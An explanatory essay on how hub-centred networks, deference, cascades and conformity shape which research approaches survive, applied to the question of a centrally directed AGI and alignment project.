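# Influential scientists, hub-centred networks and the suppression of alternative approaches

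## Networks, research choices and the question about a directed AGI project

In most sciences a small number of people receive far more attention, money and trust than their colleagues. Their judgement affects which lines of research other people take up, and sometimes which ones die out. Philosophers and economists study this influence with mathematical models in which researchers pass results along a network. Others look for it in records of grants and publications, or in the history of particular fields. The findings matter in fields where nobody yet knows which approach is best, such as artificial intelligence (AI) safety. Some people have proposed pooling the most advanced AI work in one organisation. If one leadership directed the main effort to build artificial general intelligence and make it safe, how long could its favoured approach continue after the evidence stopped supporting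 it?

### AGI and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI with the range of abilities that people have. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", so both breadth and depth of skill count. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and proposes comparing AI systems with a sample of adults on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition.

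No generally accepted test for AGI exists. The AGI Society noted this in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), after Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. OpenAI, which had just released its model GPT-6 Astra, suggested much the same. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) found pioneers of the field unconvinced. One objected to how much data and computing power current systems need, and another thought the systems lacked a creative spark. The question about leadership does not depend on who is right about when AGI arrives, because someone has to decide how to keep AI systems safe as long as they keep getting more capable.

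Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as an open scientific problem, and researchers are trying quite different approaches. In learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model towards the outputs those people prefer. In scalable oversight, less capable AI systems help to supervise more capable ones. A third approach is to build a system that predicts but does not act. The proposed "Scientist AI", for example, would estimate the probability that another system's planned action breaks a safety rule, and the action would be blocked if that probability was too high.

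These approaches rest on different assumptions, so success with one is weak evidence about the others. Human feedback works only as far as people can judge what they are shown. Scalable oversight needs trustworthy overseers, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the overseers' own unverified alignment as a core research gap. The predictive system depends on separating the ability to predict from the tendency to pursue goals.

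An alignment paradigm is a shared set of problems, methods and standards of success, so one paradigm can contain several methods. *Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures* (2026) argues that much of the field works within a single paradigm, because learning from human feedback, having a model criticise its own answers against written principles, and setting two models to debate each other all treat alignment as a problem of control. Some researchers would rather treat it as collaboration. Whether or not they are right, a laboratory could use all three methods without ever testing the shared assumption that alignment is a problem of control.

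### What direction adds to size

Alignment research is already a sizeable field. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a yearly survey of research agendas, contains about 800 links. But no single person decides what every group works on, and a researcher turned down by one laboratory can try another.

A directed AGI project would be a single organisation, national or international, that pools frontier (the most advanced available) computing power and staff under one scientific leadership. The chief scientist is the person or small group with final say over the project's research priorities, whatever the formal title. The project could be smaller than today's field and still be more directed. Unlike today's field, it could stop an approach everywhere at once with one decision, at least at the scale that only frontier computing power allows. No comparable team would then remain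 elsewhere to show what the abandoned approach would have achieved.

That creates a risk of entrenchment, where people stay committed to an approach beyond what the evidence supports because rivals lack the means to produce contrary evidence. But a chief scientist who holds to an unpopular approach through two bad years may have understood the problem earlier than everyone else, and from outside this can look like entrenchment for a long time.

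### Nodes, links and hubs

A network consists of nodes joined by links, also called edges. In models of science, the nodes are usually researchers. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and a hub is a node with far more links than most others. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews several families of networks, including one in which a few hubs have most of the links.

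Four simple shapes recur in the study of scientific communities. In a ring network, each researcher has a link to one neighbour on either side and to nobody else. In a star network, everyone has a link to one hub, and the hub is everyone's only contact. A wheel network is a ring with a hub added in the middle, so that people keep their neighbours and also hear from the hub. In a complete network, everyone has a link to everyone. With ten researchers the shapes differ as follows:

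| Network | Total links | Degree of each member | Most steps between any two members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Star | 9 | hub 9, others 1 | 2 |
| Wheel | 18 | hub 9, others 3 | 2 |
| Complete | 45 | 9 | 1 |

The star needs only nine links to put all ten researchers within two steps of each other, but it makes them all depend on one person. Without the hub, the other nine would have no contact with each other, whereas the nine outer members of a wheel would still be connected by their ring.

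A hub's role in a network model depends on what its links carry. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman uses a link to mean that two researchers see each other's experimental results. Researchers in that model don't pass on other people's results, so the outer members of a star would see the hub's experiments and their own, but not one another's. In other models, people exchange opinions and keep their evidence private. In many of these models, though, a hub can spread a mistake as quickly as a discovery.

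### An approach that nobody tries

A gambler faces two slot machines that pay out at different rates. The gambler does not know which is better and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Playing the one that looks worse costs money if it really is worse, but sticking to the one that looks better gives no new information about the other. This is called a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. More generally, a bandit problem is a repeated choice between options of unknown quality, where trying an option is the only way to get evidence about it.

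Research often has this form. Zollman's example has four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who can work on a familiar treatment or a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment that looks better to them, so only C and D test the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but both trials come out mildly against it. Each such result has a 40 per cent chance if the new treatment is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse, so the chance that both trials mislead is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

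All four researchers see both results and revise their estimates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The estimates fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below a half, so the researchers return to the familiar treatment. They already know its success rate, and further work on it gives them no evidence about the new one. They have permanently abandoned the better treatment, although none of them reasoned badly. If D had not heard about C's trial, D's estimate would have stayed at about 0.56, and D would have run another trial of the new treatment.

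Underrating an approach is therefore more dangerous than overrating it. People who overrate an approach keep using it, and disappointing results may change their minds. But if everyone avoids an approach because they underrate it, there are no new results to correct them, and the mistake can last as long as they keep avoiding it.

In a well-known case from medicine, researchers in the mid-twentieth century gave up the idea that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, which turned out decades later to be largely right. This is usually blamed on a large study by Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) re-examined that explanation in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*. The case is a good example of a field dropping a sound hypothesis too early, but much weaker evidence of how much influence a single study can have.

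The favoured approach may escape proper scrutiny when it has no competitor. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that a theory's failures often become visible only when it is compared with an incompatible rival. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) starts from this argument. An alignment approach that produces well-behaved systems in every test its supporters have designed may have a flaw that only people working from other assumptions would think to look for.

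### Diversity that ends

The remedy is transient diversity, a spread of approaches that lasts long enough for the community to recognise the better one and then gives way to agreement. The diversity should not last for ever, because work on an inferior approach uses up people and money, and in medicine it can harm patients. The four medical researchers had this diversity for only one round, which was too short.

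According to *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (2024), many arrangements, including individual inertia, noisy communication and sparse networks, improve group decisions by keeping the group's approaches diverse for longer. They also delay agreement, and the delay is not always worth it. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that having fewer links does not help in every setting of the models.

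How much diversity helps depends on how hard the problem is. In a later survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman explains that a bandit problem is difficult when the options are close in quality or the results vary widely between trials. If one option is plainly better, individuals will usually find it without help, and diversity adds little. Alignment looks like one of the difficult cases. Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in a test, but the results are only indirect evidence of how a more capable system will act later.

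Direction might help here. Zollman describes exploration as a public good because whoever tries the unpromising option bears any loss, while the whole group gets the information. People who choose for themselves may therefore explore too little. A chief scientist can assign a team to an approach that nobody would choose for career reasons, fund it for three years, and close it down if it fails. Solving the bandit problem requires somebody to keep trying the option that looks worse, but this doesn't imply that a hierarchy must explore less than a free community. Under a single leadership, however, whether anyone keeps trying that option depends on one decision.

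### Four kinds of influence

Influence takes several forms, which work differently and call for different remedies. A researcher on a directed AGI project might think that purely predictive systems deserve a serious trial, while her chief scientist prefers scalable oversight.

The chief scientist may affect her work just by passing on results. He hears from every team, so her beliefs depend partly on what he tells her, though she gives a result the same weight whoever reports it. A hub helps because useful findings reach everyone quickly. But two unlucky early trials of predictive systems could also put off every team in the same week, as unlucky early trials put off the four medical researchers.

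She may also copy him out of deference, moving to scalable oversight because he has chosen it, without weighing the evidence behind his choice. Hemmatian and colleagues distinguish copying the majority from copying people of high standing, and point out that either habit can help or harm a group, depending on how fast conditions change and how reliable other people's judgement is compared with one's own.

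A simulation by Hallgren and colleagues shows the difference between sharing information and sharing a preference. They gave sixteen simulated chemists two rival theories of burning: phlogiston theory, in which burning matter gives off a substance, and oxygen theory, in which it takes one up. Eight chemists observed how much gas a burning material absorbed, on which both theories made the same prediction. The other eight observed the change in the material's mass, which favoured oxygen. When the chemists told one another only what each theory predicted, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston, the wrong theory. When they also shared which theory they favoured and how strongly, both groups settled on oxygen. Adopting others' preferences helped here because the chemists with the decisive evidence held the right view. If they had held the wrong view, sharing preferences would presumably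 have spread the error just as well.

Control of resources can stop a researcher's work without changing her mind. Suppose the researcher has seen all the results, defers to nobody and still wants to test a predictive system, but the chief scientist refuses her the computing time. This is gatekeeping, which means controlling who receives the money, jobs, equipment or publication needed to work in a field. Better communication cannot help her, because the results that might persuade him do not exist until someone runs the experiment. Refusals are not sinister in themselves, since computing time is scarce, most proposals in any field have to be turned down, and a gatekeeper with good judgement prevents a great deal of waste.

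Finally, the chief scientist can discourage rivals merely by being there. A researcher may expect that a proposal against his known view would fail, or that she could not make a name in a subject he dominates, so she works on something else and never joins the project. He may never learn that she exists, and he might even have welcomed the challenge. This influence is the hardest of the four to observe, because it leaves no rejected application and a discouraged researcher looks the same in the records as one who was never interested.

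In ordinary science, different people often hold these powers. Colleagues all over the world may copy a theorist who has no grants to give, while an official with no scientific followers distributes large ones. A directed AGI project could give all four powers to one office, and a remedy for one might then leave the others unchanged. For example, if the project published every internal result, the researcher would know as much as her chief scientist about predictive systems, but she would still need his permission to use the computers.

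## What a central hub does to group learning

Most mathematical models of hubs leave out gatekeeping and cover only the effects of many people hearing from the same person. In some models, people run experiments and see the results of some of the others. In other models, everyone already has an opinion, and the group only has to combine them. A hub can do harm in both kinds of model, but for different reasons, and extra links that help in one can hurt in the other.

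### Learning from other people's results

The four medical researchers who gave up a better treatment are part of a model that Zollman adapted from *Learning from Neighbours*, by the economists Bala and Goyal (1998). Bala and Goyal wanted to know whether people who learn from their own and their neighbours' experience, such as farmers considering a new crop, end up making the best choice.

The simplest version has two options. The familiar one succeeds half the time, and everybody knows this. The new one is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. Suppose it succeeds 60 per cent of the time if it is good and 40 per cent if it is bad. Each person starts with some probability that it is good, and these starting beliefs can differ. The model then runs in rounds:

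1. Each person chooses the option with the higher expected payoff. That means the new option for anyone who thinks it more likely good than bad, and the familiar one for everyone else.
2. Each choice succeeds or fails by chance, independently of the others.
3. People see their own result and their neighbours' results.
4. They update by Bayes' rule. A success with the new option multiplies the odds that it is good (the probability that it is good divided by the probability that it is bad) by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A failure divides the odds by 1.5. Results with the familiar option change nothing, since it succeeds half the time either way.

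Bala and Goyal simplified their model in two ways. People look only one round ahead, so they never try an option they think is worse just to learn about it. They also learn only from results, not from what their neighbours choose, so nobody picks an option just because others do.

In a connected society, where a chain of neighbours links any two people, everyone ends up with the same average payoff because people who see a neighbour doing persistently better eventually switch. If one of two options is better, the whole society therefore settles on either the better option or the worse one, and which it settles on can depend on who sees whom.

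### The royal family

*Learning from Neighbors* (1996), the earlier working paper, contains the best-known example. Suppose the new option is good and people stand in an endless row, where each sees only her own results and those of her two immediate neighbours. Everybody starts mildly in favour of the new option, with a probability between 0.5 and 0.69.

This society always finds the better option because somebody always persists with it. With a success rate of 60 per cent, there is a one-in-three chance that a person's failures never outnumber her successes, however long the record grows. The chance that this holds for a woman in the row and both her neighbours is 1 in 27, and if it does, she never has reason to give up. A long row contains many separate trios like this, and their results are independent. In a row of 600 people there are 200 trios, and the chance that the middle person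 gives up in every one of them is at most (26/27)²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1,900. In an endless row it is zero. One persistent person is enough, because her neighbours see her successes, their other neighbours see theirs, and the better option spreads along the row.

Bala and Goyal then let everybody also see the results of the same five people, whom they called the royal family. The chance that all five fail in the first round is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. If they do, everyone else sees five failures and at most three successes, her own and her two neighbours'. Failures outnumber successes by at least two, which divides the odds by 2.25 or more. Someone who began at 0.6 falls to 0.4 or lower, and everybody else in the row also falls below a half. They all switch permanently to the familiar option.

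In that first round an unlimited number of people tried the new option, and about 60 per cent of them succeeded. That evidence would have corrected the mistake, but nobody saw more than eight pieces of it, and everybody saw the same five failures. The five were no less competent than anyone else and had no authority. If the others stopped seeing their results, the society would again be certain to find the better option.

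The figure of 1 per cent applies only to this example, since it depends on the success rate and the number of royals. More importantly, it does not shrink as the population grows. A single eminent scientist would have the same effect as the five royals if their laboratory ran five trials while everybody else ran one. One trial would not be enough, because nobody in the model trusts a hub's result more than a neighbour's, so one failure by a central person could not outweigh three local successes.

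Bala and Goyal found two conditions that restore learning even when there is a royal family. The first is that starting beliefs vary so widely that, for any level of confidence, the population contains someone at least that confident in the new option. Someone will then keep trying it despite bad results. The second is that a single trial can occasionally give evidence strong enough to outweigh any given run of failures. In the example, one success multiplies the odds by only 1.5, but if much stronger results were possible, someone in an unlimited population would get one and keep trying the new option.

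Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) modelled a royal family network of people who plan ahead and choose strategically. When each person's private evidence had limited strength, the society could still settle into patterns of behaviour in which it failed to learn.

### Rings, wheels and complete networks

Research fields are finite, so there is always some chance that everyone in one is unlucky. Zollman therefore simulated small groups. He made the new option slightly better than the familiar one and gave each researcher a random starting belief between 0 and 1, so that about half of them began with each option. A run ended in failure when everyone was using the familiar option, or in success when everyone put the probability that the new option was better above 0.9999. He ran each network 10,000 times.

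At every group size, the ring reached the right answer most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The order for speed was the reverse. Larger complete networks reached the right answer faster than smaller ones, whereas larger rings and wheels took longer. This trade-off between accuracy and speed exists only when the new option is better. If the familiar option is better, every group eventually returns to it, and the links affect only how soon.

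Zollman concluded that the wheel did worse than the ring because it had more links, not because it had a hub. The complete network, which has no hub, did worst of all. He also tested every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, density (the share of possible links that exist) predicted success better than any other common measure. Clustering, the tendency of a person's neighbours to have links with each other, improved the prediction a little, and less clustering was better. Inequality in the number of links did not correlate with success. He concluded that removing the hub's special position by linking everybody to everybody would not repair the harm.

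The complete network, in which everyone shares results with everyone else, is less reliable mainly because unlucky results reach the whole group. Zollman compared the complete six-person network with the most reliable one. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed option in the complete network. When only one person was still working on the new option, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody working on it a round later. Sharing every result had brought people's beliefs closer to the middle, where one more bad result could make them switch.

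But this conclusion holds only for small groups. If 1,000 people with Bala and Goyal's starting beliefs form a complete network, everybody tries the new option in the first round and sees all 1,000 results. About 600 are successes, and the chance of fewer than 500 is below one in a billion. If the same 1,000 people were linked in a ring with a royal family of five, the royals' results would mislead them at least 1 per cent of the time. Unequal visibility causes the problem there, and more links would cure it. Which explanation fits a real field depends on how much independent evidence each round brings. A field with thousands of members may have only six teams that can run the decisive experiment, which makes it a small group for this purpose.

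Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had just enough links to keep the group connected, as a star does. So when people share only results, the number of links is no reason to expect a star to do badly, even though it is the most unequal network.

Visibility can also eliminate an approach that is just as good as the one that survives. Bala and Goyal considered two groups that began with different options, not knowing that the options were equally good. Both options had some chance of surviving indefinitely when the groups had few links with each other, but when everyone could see everyone else, the whole society settled on one option, and which one could depend on luck.

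### How narrow the conditions are

In Zollman's simulations, the new option succeeded 50.1 per cent of the time and the familiar one 50 per cent. Rosenstock and colleagues tested larger differences, and also varied the size of the group and the number of trials each researcher ran per round.

With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points once the new option's success rate reached 51 per cent, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent and above. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network was right in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network. A delay that long would rarely be worthwhile for a gain of less than one percentage point. Running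 fewer trials per round increased the ring's advantage.

Fewer links therefore help when the options are nearly equal, there are few researchers and each round brings little data. Outside that range, they only slow the researchers down. The ring's advantage faded in these simulations, but Rosenstock and colleagues never found the ring doing worse than the complete network. They concentrated on those two networks, so their results show how much the number of links matters but not how a wheel's hub would fare under the same changes.

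Zollman's 2010 version of the model drops one artificial assumption of the 2007 version, that people know the new option's success rate is one of two numbers, such as 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. People in the 2010 version treat every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as possible and adjust how likely they think each rate is as results come in. Zollman again found sparse networks more reliable. He also found that groups could preserve their diversity if members began with strong opinions, because a few bad results did not change their minds.

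Changing how researchers choose between options can reverse the ranking of the networks. Rosenstock and colleagues reran another model, by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which researchers usually take the option with the best record but sometimes try the other one. The ring did better when they did this 5 per cent of the time, and the complete network did better when they did it 35 per cent of the time. If researchers explore enough on their own, the unpopular option still gets tested without isolation, and everyone can benefit from seeing all the data. Instead of cutting communication, Rosenstock and colleagues therefore preferred that researchers keep testing options that look worse and require more evidence before dropping one.

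The effect of adding links also depends on what people send each other. Angere and Olsson (2017), in *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!*, used a different simulation, in which people pass on claims rather than experimental results. Adding links made these groups less accurate too. But when people passed on only claims they were nearly certain of, and did not repeat a claim without new evidence, adding links could make the groups more accurate. Extra links do harm when they connect people to someone like a chief scientist who repeats an old conclusion at every meeting.

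In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone, which Angere and Olsson describe, participants guessed numbers over 15 rounds and saw their neighbours' scores. When a fairly good answer was easy to find and the best one was hard to find, fully connected groups quickly settled on the fairly good answer and stayed there. Groups made up of small, loosely linked clusters were slower but found the best answer more reliably. This trade-off between speed and reliability gives some support to the claim about links, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of a hub.

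### Combining opinions that people already have

The hub's position matters far more when people exchange opinions. In the linear pooling model, each person starts with an estimate of some quantity and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of her own and her neighbours' current estimates. Person i's opinion in round t is pᵢ(t) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t − 1), where Tᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to j and each person's weights add up to 1. No new evidence arrives, and the weights stay the same.

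In a star network of ten people, the hub is connected to the other nine, who are connected only to her. If each person averages equally over her own opinion and her neighbours', the hub gives a weight of one tenth to everybody, including herself. Each of the others gives half the weight to her own opinion and half to the hub's. Suppose the nine begin with the right answer and the hub's estimate is 28 units too high.

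| Round | Hub's error | Each colleague's error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 28 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 9.7 |
| Eventually | 10 | 10 |

After one round the hub has the plain average of all ten starting opinions, which is the best estimate available if everyone is equally reliable. If she announced it and everybody adopted it, the group would be wrong by only 2.8. Further discussion makes the estimate worse, because the colleagues have by now mixed the hub's first opinion into their own. When she listens to all nine of them equally, she takes that opinion back in from each one and unknowingly counts her own mistake again.

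A person's influence is the final weight of her starting opinion. It equals the sum, over everyone who listens to her (including herself), of the listener's influence multiplied by the weight the listener gives her. If the hub's influence is h and each colleague's is w, then h = h/10 + 9w/2, so h = 5w. Since h + 9w = 1, the hub's starting opinion gets a final weight of 10/28, or about 36 per cent, and each colleague's gets 2/28, or about 7 per cent.

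If everyone's starting errors are independent and equally large on average, the variance of the group's error is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is (10² + 9 × 2²)/28², or 0.173, for the star and 0.1 for ten equal weights. The star's consensus therefore has about 1.7 times the error variance of an equally weighted average, making it roughly as accurate as a plain average of six people's estimates instead of ten.

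The same calculation for the other networks gives a very different ranking from the one in the bandit problem:

| Network of ten | Hub's final weight | Each other member's weight | Error variance (equal weights = 1) | Hub's weight in a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | no hub | 10% | 1.00 | no hub |
| Complete | no hub | 10% | 1.00 | no hub |
| Wheel | 22% | 9% | 1.15 | one fifth |
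| Star | 36% | 7% | 1.73 | one third |

The complete network was the least reliable of Zollman's three, but it ties for first place in linear pooling. The evidence has already been gathered when pooling begins, so early agreement cannot stop anyone gathering it, and the quality of the result depends only on whether everyone's share counts equally. No single network is best for a group that has to both experiment and pool opinions. For example, a network with both a hub and a ring produces better pooled opinions than a star, but makes experimenters less reliable than a ring alone does.

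### Why more members do not help

In a star of n people, the hub's initial estimate has a weight of n/(3n − 2) in the final consensus. This weight falls towards one third as the group grows but never goes below it. The error variance of the consensus therefore cannot drop below a ninth of an individual's, so a star of a million people is slightly less accurate than the plain average of nine people's estimates.

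Golub and Jackson (2010) proved in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that, as a society grows, its consensus converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. When links run both ways and people weight all their neighbours equally, this happens if and only if the largest number of links anyone has, divided by the sum of everybody's links, goes to zero. This fraction goes to zero in a ring or a complete network, but not in a star or a wheel.

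A hub can be a small group as well as one person. Jackson and Golub showed that any small group will prevent convergence on the truth if everybody else keeps giving it, directly or through intermediaries, at least some fixed share of their attention. They also found that how fast a society agrees is not necessarily related to how accurate it is, so quick agreement is not evidence that the society is right or wrong.

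If the hub knows more than the others, she should have more influence than they do. The best weights are proportional to each person's precision, the inverse of her error variance. The star gives the hub five times a colleague's weight, which is ideal if her precision is exactly five times theirs, meaning that her typical error is less than half as large. But the star beats equal weighting as soon as her precision is more than about 2.7 times a colleague's. An outstanding scientist might well be that much more precise in her own speciality, but she keeps the same extra weight when the discussion moves to something she knows no more about than her colleagues do.

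Experiments partly support the model. In his later survey, Zollman describes two studies, by Brandts, Giritligil and Weber in 2015 and by Becker, Brackbill and Centola in 2017, in which group estimates leaned towards the first guesses of the best-connected people. But Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson found that a network with mostly local links did better than a complete one, which under the model should be among the best. So there is reasonable evidence that well-connected people have extra influence, but much less that real groups follow the averaging formula in detail.

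### A hub who knows she is a hub

The hub in the ten-person star makes the avoidable mistake of treating her colleagues' opinions as new information when they partly reflect her own. In the model in *Consensus and Disagreement* (Banerjee and Compte, 2023), each person chooses how quickly to move towards her neighbours' opinions and how much weight to keep giving her original opinion, so as to make her final opinion as accurate as possible.

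The problem disappears when communication is perfect. People's choices then lead to a consensus that makes the best use of all their information, in any connected network, including a star. The faster someone changes their opinion, the less influence they have on the consensus, so the hub should move quickly and the others slowly. In a star of ten people, for instance, all ten starting opinions count equally if the hub replaces her opinion each round with the average of her colleagues' opinions, while each colleague moves only a ninth of the way towards hers.

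Real communication is imperfect, and even small errors change the result. Banerjee and Compte assume that each listener consistently hears others' opinions as slightly higher or lower than they are. With ordinary averaging, this error returns to the listener through the network, the listener adds it again, and opinions drift without limit. People can stop the drift by giving their original opinion some weight in every round. Everybody in the model does this, but the hub of a ten-person star gives her original opinion only about a ninth of the weight that each colleague gives his own, and in a very large star she gives hers almost none.

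A hub who understood her position would give her own signal little weight. Even then, the star network did worse than a complete network, and worse than a circle in which each person listens to one neighbour. The hub can still mishear others, and because everybody depends on her account of what the others think, her errors reach all of them. Similarly, a chief scientist who gave her own opinion little weight would remove much of her excess influence, but a project that relied on her summaries would still share her misunderstandings.

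Banerjee and Compte also found that everyone, including the hub, held on to their original opinions less than was best for the group. Each person considered her own accuracy but overlooked how her independent view helped the others.

### Ideas that need a second endorsement

A star network is a good way to spread information. In one economic model that Zollman describes, links carry useful information but take resources to maintain. Depending on how much they take, the best network for the group is empty, complete or a star. If researchers have little time for meetings, sending everything through one well-informed person can be sensible.

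A central scientist can spread an idea quickly only if hearing it once is enough to persuade someone. People often want to hear an unfamiliar idea from several others before they adopt it, a pattern network researchers call complex contagion. Suppose each person adopts an idea only after two others have independently endorsed it. In a star network of ten people, the nine outer members are each connected only to the scientist at the centre, so they can never hear two endorsements. She can adopt the idea if two of them already hold it, but she cannot then persuade the rest. She can still pass on a routine result to all nine in one step, because they don't need a second opinion on it.

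A wheel solves the problem that a star creates. Suppose two adjacent members of a ten-person wheel hold the idea. The hub hears it from both and adopts it. The next person along the ring then hears it from the hub and a neighbour and adopts it too, and after five rounds everybody has it. The idea would not spread around a plain ring, because the next person along would hear it from only one neighbour. It spreads when linked people also share a third contact, the same clustering that made Zollman's experimenters slightly less reliable. How often ideas spread in this way is still in dispute. Zollman cites several studies of social media that support complex contagion and one that contradicts it, and people may well want more endorsements before changing their research than before repeating a slogan.

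## Conformity and deference to prestigious scientists

No agent in Zollman's simulations used a treatment just because another agent was using it. Real scientists often follow one another, and how they do so affects how much evidence the group ends up with.

Suppose a doctor has to choose between two treatments after her colleagues have chosen. She might study their trial results and decide for herself. The group then loses nothing, because her judgement still reflects everything she has seen. She might instead conform, using the treatment her colleagues use because disagreeing is unpleasant or bad for her career. She may privately think they are wrong, but she stops running the trials that could show it. She might copy whoever has the best record. That can spread a good method, but it leaves the group with fewer methods to compare, and the record may be partly due to luck. Or she might defer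 to an eminent scientist, in which case nobody else learns what she had found out herself.

Everyone at a hospital could have come to use the same treatment in any of these ways, so we can infer little from their agreement alone about how much evidence supports the treatment.

### When the leader speaks first

Deference can harm a group even when everyone who defers is being sensible. Suppose a field has to decide whether a hypothesis is true, and the hypothesis is initially as likely to be true as false. An eminent scientist, who is right 90 per cent of the time, announces her conclusion first. Then 25 colleagues, who are each right 70 per cent of the time, announce theirs one after another. Each hears the earlier conclusions but not the reasons for them.

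The leader announces that the hypothesis is true, but the first colleague's own work suggests that it is false. Given her conclusion alone, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour. His evidence divides them by 7/3, which leaves 27 to 7, so the hypothesis is still 79 per cent likely to be true. If he wants to be right, he should agree with her. He would also have agreed if his own work had supported her, so the second colleague learns nothing from his announcement and is in the same position he was in. All 25 therefore agree with the leader, and the group is wrong whenever she is, which is 10 per cent of the time.

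If the 25 had written down their conclusions before hearing anyone else's, a majority vote would have been wrong only about 1.7 per cent of the time. Letting the leader decide whenever the vote was 13 to 12 would have reduced this to about 1 per cent.

Economists call this an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a situation in which people do best to act in the same way whatever their private information. By deferring, each colleague is right 90 per cent of the time instead of 70, but the group loses 25 independent judgements.

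A cascade can start without a leader. If the 25 colleagues announced their conclusions in turn, and anyone undecided tossed a coin, a cascade would begin as soon as one side was two ahead. By Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula, it would be right only about 75 per cent of the time. Following a leader who is right 90 per cent of the time is therefore clearly better than an open discussion among equals, though much worse than a secret vote. A leader who is right 71 per cent of the time makes the open discussion worse, because everyone still follows her and the group can do no better than she does.

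The example assumes that the colleagues' errors are independent. If a shared misconception led all 25 to the wrong answer on one question in ten, a majority vote would be wrong at least 10 per cent of the time and would be no more reliable than the leader. The example also assumes that the colleagues know how reliable she is and give only yes-or-no answers. If they announced probabilities instead, there would be no cascade. A colleague whose work supported the leader would say 95 per cent and one whose work contradicted her would say 79 per cent, so everyone could tell what each person had found. Sharing the evidence itself would also prevent the cascade.

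New public evidence can break a cascade. One contrary result as reliable as the leader would return the odds to even, and the next colleague would then rely on his own work. Two contrary results as reliable as a colleague's would also be enough, as would the arrival of someone who is more accurate than the leader or merely believes he is. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe cascades as fragile because everyone in them knows how little information they rest on.

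Some courts have tried to prevent cascades by having senior judges vote last. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention the ancient Sanhedrin and the courts of the US Navy. In the example, this alone would not help, because the junior colleagues would hear one another and start their own cascade. The leader would know that their agreement was only about 75 per cent reliable, so she would follow her own judgement and still be wrong 10 per cent of the time. She would learn much more if each of them committed to a view before hearing the others.

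### Agreeing for its own sake

People in a cascade want only to be right, but many people also want to agree with those around them. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, cite an early experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people went along with their peers' obviously wrong answers about 30 per cent of the time. They added this wish for agreement to the bandit model. If a of someone's neighbours used option A in the last round and b used option B, the value she expects from A is

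expected success rate of A + k(a − b),

and the value she expects from B is its own expected success rate plus k(b − a). The number k measures how much she cares about agreement. She therefore chooses B only if she thinks its success rate is higher than A's by more than 2k(a − b). If all nine of her neighbours use A and k is 0.005, B has to look more than 9 percentage points better. If k is 0.1, it has to look 180 points better, which is impossible, so she will never be the only one to try it.

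Weatherall and O'Connor simulated groups of ten people in random networks, choosing between option A, which succeeded 50 per cent of the time, and option B, which succeeded 55 per cent of the time. When k, the weight people gave to agreeing with others, was zero, 96 per cent of groups settled on B. When k was 0.1, 55 per cent did, little better than chance. Conformity did more harm when there were more options. With five options, groups found the best one 19 per cent of the time when k was 0.5, compared with more than 88 per cent when k was zero. Conformity did less harm when the best option was much better than the rest.

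In some groups, everyone ended up using the worse option, although some members privately knew the other was better. In networks made of two tight clusters joined by a single link, the clusters could also settle permanently on different options. The person with the outside link saw the better results and believed them, but kept doing what her own cluster did. New evidence would probably break a cascade, but these people already had the evidence and did not act on it.

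The shape of the network mattered much more once people cared about agreement. With k at 0.1, the ring chose the better option in 87 per cent of runs and the wheel in only 57 per cent. Weatherall and O'Connor explain that the hub of a wheel has the most influence on others and is under the most pressure from them. The number of neighbours also matters, because someone in a ring with one neighbour using each option is under no net pressure and can go by the evidence. In a ten-person wheel everyone has an odd number of neighbours, so one side always has a majority. When k is 0.1, a majority of one outweighs a difference of up to 20 percentage points between the options, and the real difference was only 5.

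A hub who ignored the pressure to conform might do much better. Weatherall and O'Connor give the example of Princess Caroline, who had two of her daughters inoculated against smallpox in 1722, when most English physicians were resisting the practice. Inoculation then spread quickly among the nobility. Caroline was influential and had little need to fit in, a combination their model leaves out. They also found that groups became more accurate if people sometimes ignored the pressure and acted on their own beliefs. They warn that many of their detailed results change with the model's settings, but conformity did harm under nearly all settings.

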